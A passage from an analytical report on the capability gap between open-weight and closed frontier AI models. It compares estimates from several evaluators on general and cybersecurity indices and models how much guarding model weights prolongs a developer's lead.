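| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka put the gap at 93 days. The gap had grown by 29 days only because time had passed, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

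For 64 days, the only publicly available models at Fable 5.1's level were closed. In early December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, the best downloadable model was 93 days out of date.

Even among closed models, no single company held the lead alone for long. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1.

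The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch AI concluded that open models were six to seven months behind. The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

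### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, on 4 November 2026 | General index, on the day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | General index, a month after release | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 | General index, averaged over time | 4 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of tasks, mostly software | 4.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
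| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index, some time after release | 6 to 7 months |

Timing explains part of the difference. If a new open-weight model came out every 120 days, each 64 days behind at release, the gap would grow from 64 days to 184 before the next release. It would average 124 days, about the four months that Epoch AI found for the start of 2026.

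Timing also accounts for some of the cybersecurity gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) already discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the model was not new in October. The first closed models to beat its score came out in April. If GLM-5.3's weights were public by 21 August, Raschka's method would put it less than five months behind on release. Epoch AI's estimate also came before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

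Some of the estimates start from the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Let *D* be the time in which closed models double this length, and *r* the ratio between the best closed and open models. Then:

gap = *D* × log₂(*r*)

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. They can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, which gives them a lead of 4.4 months. The same lead in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the doubling time were three months, a 4.4-month lead would mean handling tasks 2.8 times as long.

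It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that open models are doubling every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up in about 11 months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a narrower cybersecurity gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average gap of three months on its general index, so the gap has grown slightly by that measure. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every period by one set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era."

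The choice of tests may matter even more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, which would explain the difference. Some of it may be spurious, since private testers may use outside hosts that serve open models badly. If the factor of two applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have been about four months behind on release instead of two. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding, although no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

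Computing power can hide or exaggerate a gap between models. In tests by Lyptus Research, described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex managed hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. Lyptus found that the length of task models can manage doubles every 5.7 months, so progress in models would take ten months to produce the same improvement. A group with an older model and plenty of processors might therefore do more damage than one with the newest model and few processors. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so their gap with closed models would be smaller at equal cost than at equal numbers of tokens.

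### The models nobody outside can test

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, and its own staff must have had it before both dates.

Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working internally 60 days before its release. Anthropic would then have had that level of ability for 124 days before anyone could download a model that matched it, almost twice the 64 days Raschka's method gives. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, so the gap between the two companies could be longer or shorter than 64 days.

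Public scores therefore miss the part of Pilz and colleagues' critical period that comes before the first release. They also do not show whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. If a model that scores 160 can break into hospital networks, GLM-5.3 can help anyone do so, even though closed models have reached 171.

### What guarding the file is still worth

An owner's exclusive hold on an ability ends when somebody else gets the model file or builds an equally good model. The table shows how long the owner can expect to have the ability to itself if the file has a constant chance of leaking each year.

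| Time until others build an equal | If the file has a 10% chance of getting out each year | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 2.8 months |
| 6 months | 5.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 years | 21.6 months | 13.0 months |
| 5 years | 46.6 months | 16.8 months |

If competitors need only three months, much better security gains the owner about a week on average. If they need five years, it gains two and a half years. Guarding a file is therefore worth most when the model is far ahead of anything that others can build. (Averages are less comforting when a single theft could be catastrophic, since the file might get out on the first day.)

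A thief who stole a closed model already on sale would also gain months, because an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is so close behind. That is less than the loss *AI Security Priorities* describes when it warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". An unreleased model could be worth a good deal more to a thief, and developers should guard it best.

The darknet argument explains LLaMA and Miqu well, but a developer can also lose its lead without its model leaking. Hosting seems to have kept every leading closed model off the public internet, which supports the view that technology can exclude others from the file itself. But others have still published models that do nearly the same things a few months later, partly with the help of distillation. A free model of similar quality also gives most people even less reason to look for stolen weights than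 a cheap service does.

The know-how behind a model is harder to secure than the file. RAND extended its security levels to this knowledge in a later report, and points out that it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

Control over the file lets a developer choose who uses the model first. Defenders who got Fable 5.1 on the day of its public release had 64 days before anyone could download an equally strong model. If Anthropic had given it to them 60 days earlier, they would have had 124 days, provided that Moonshot did not release its equally strong model any sooner.
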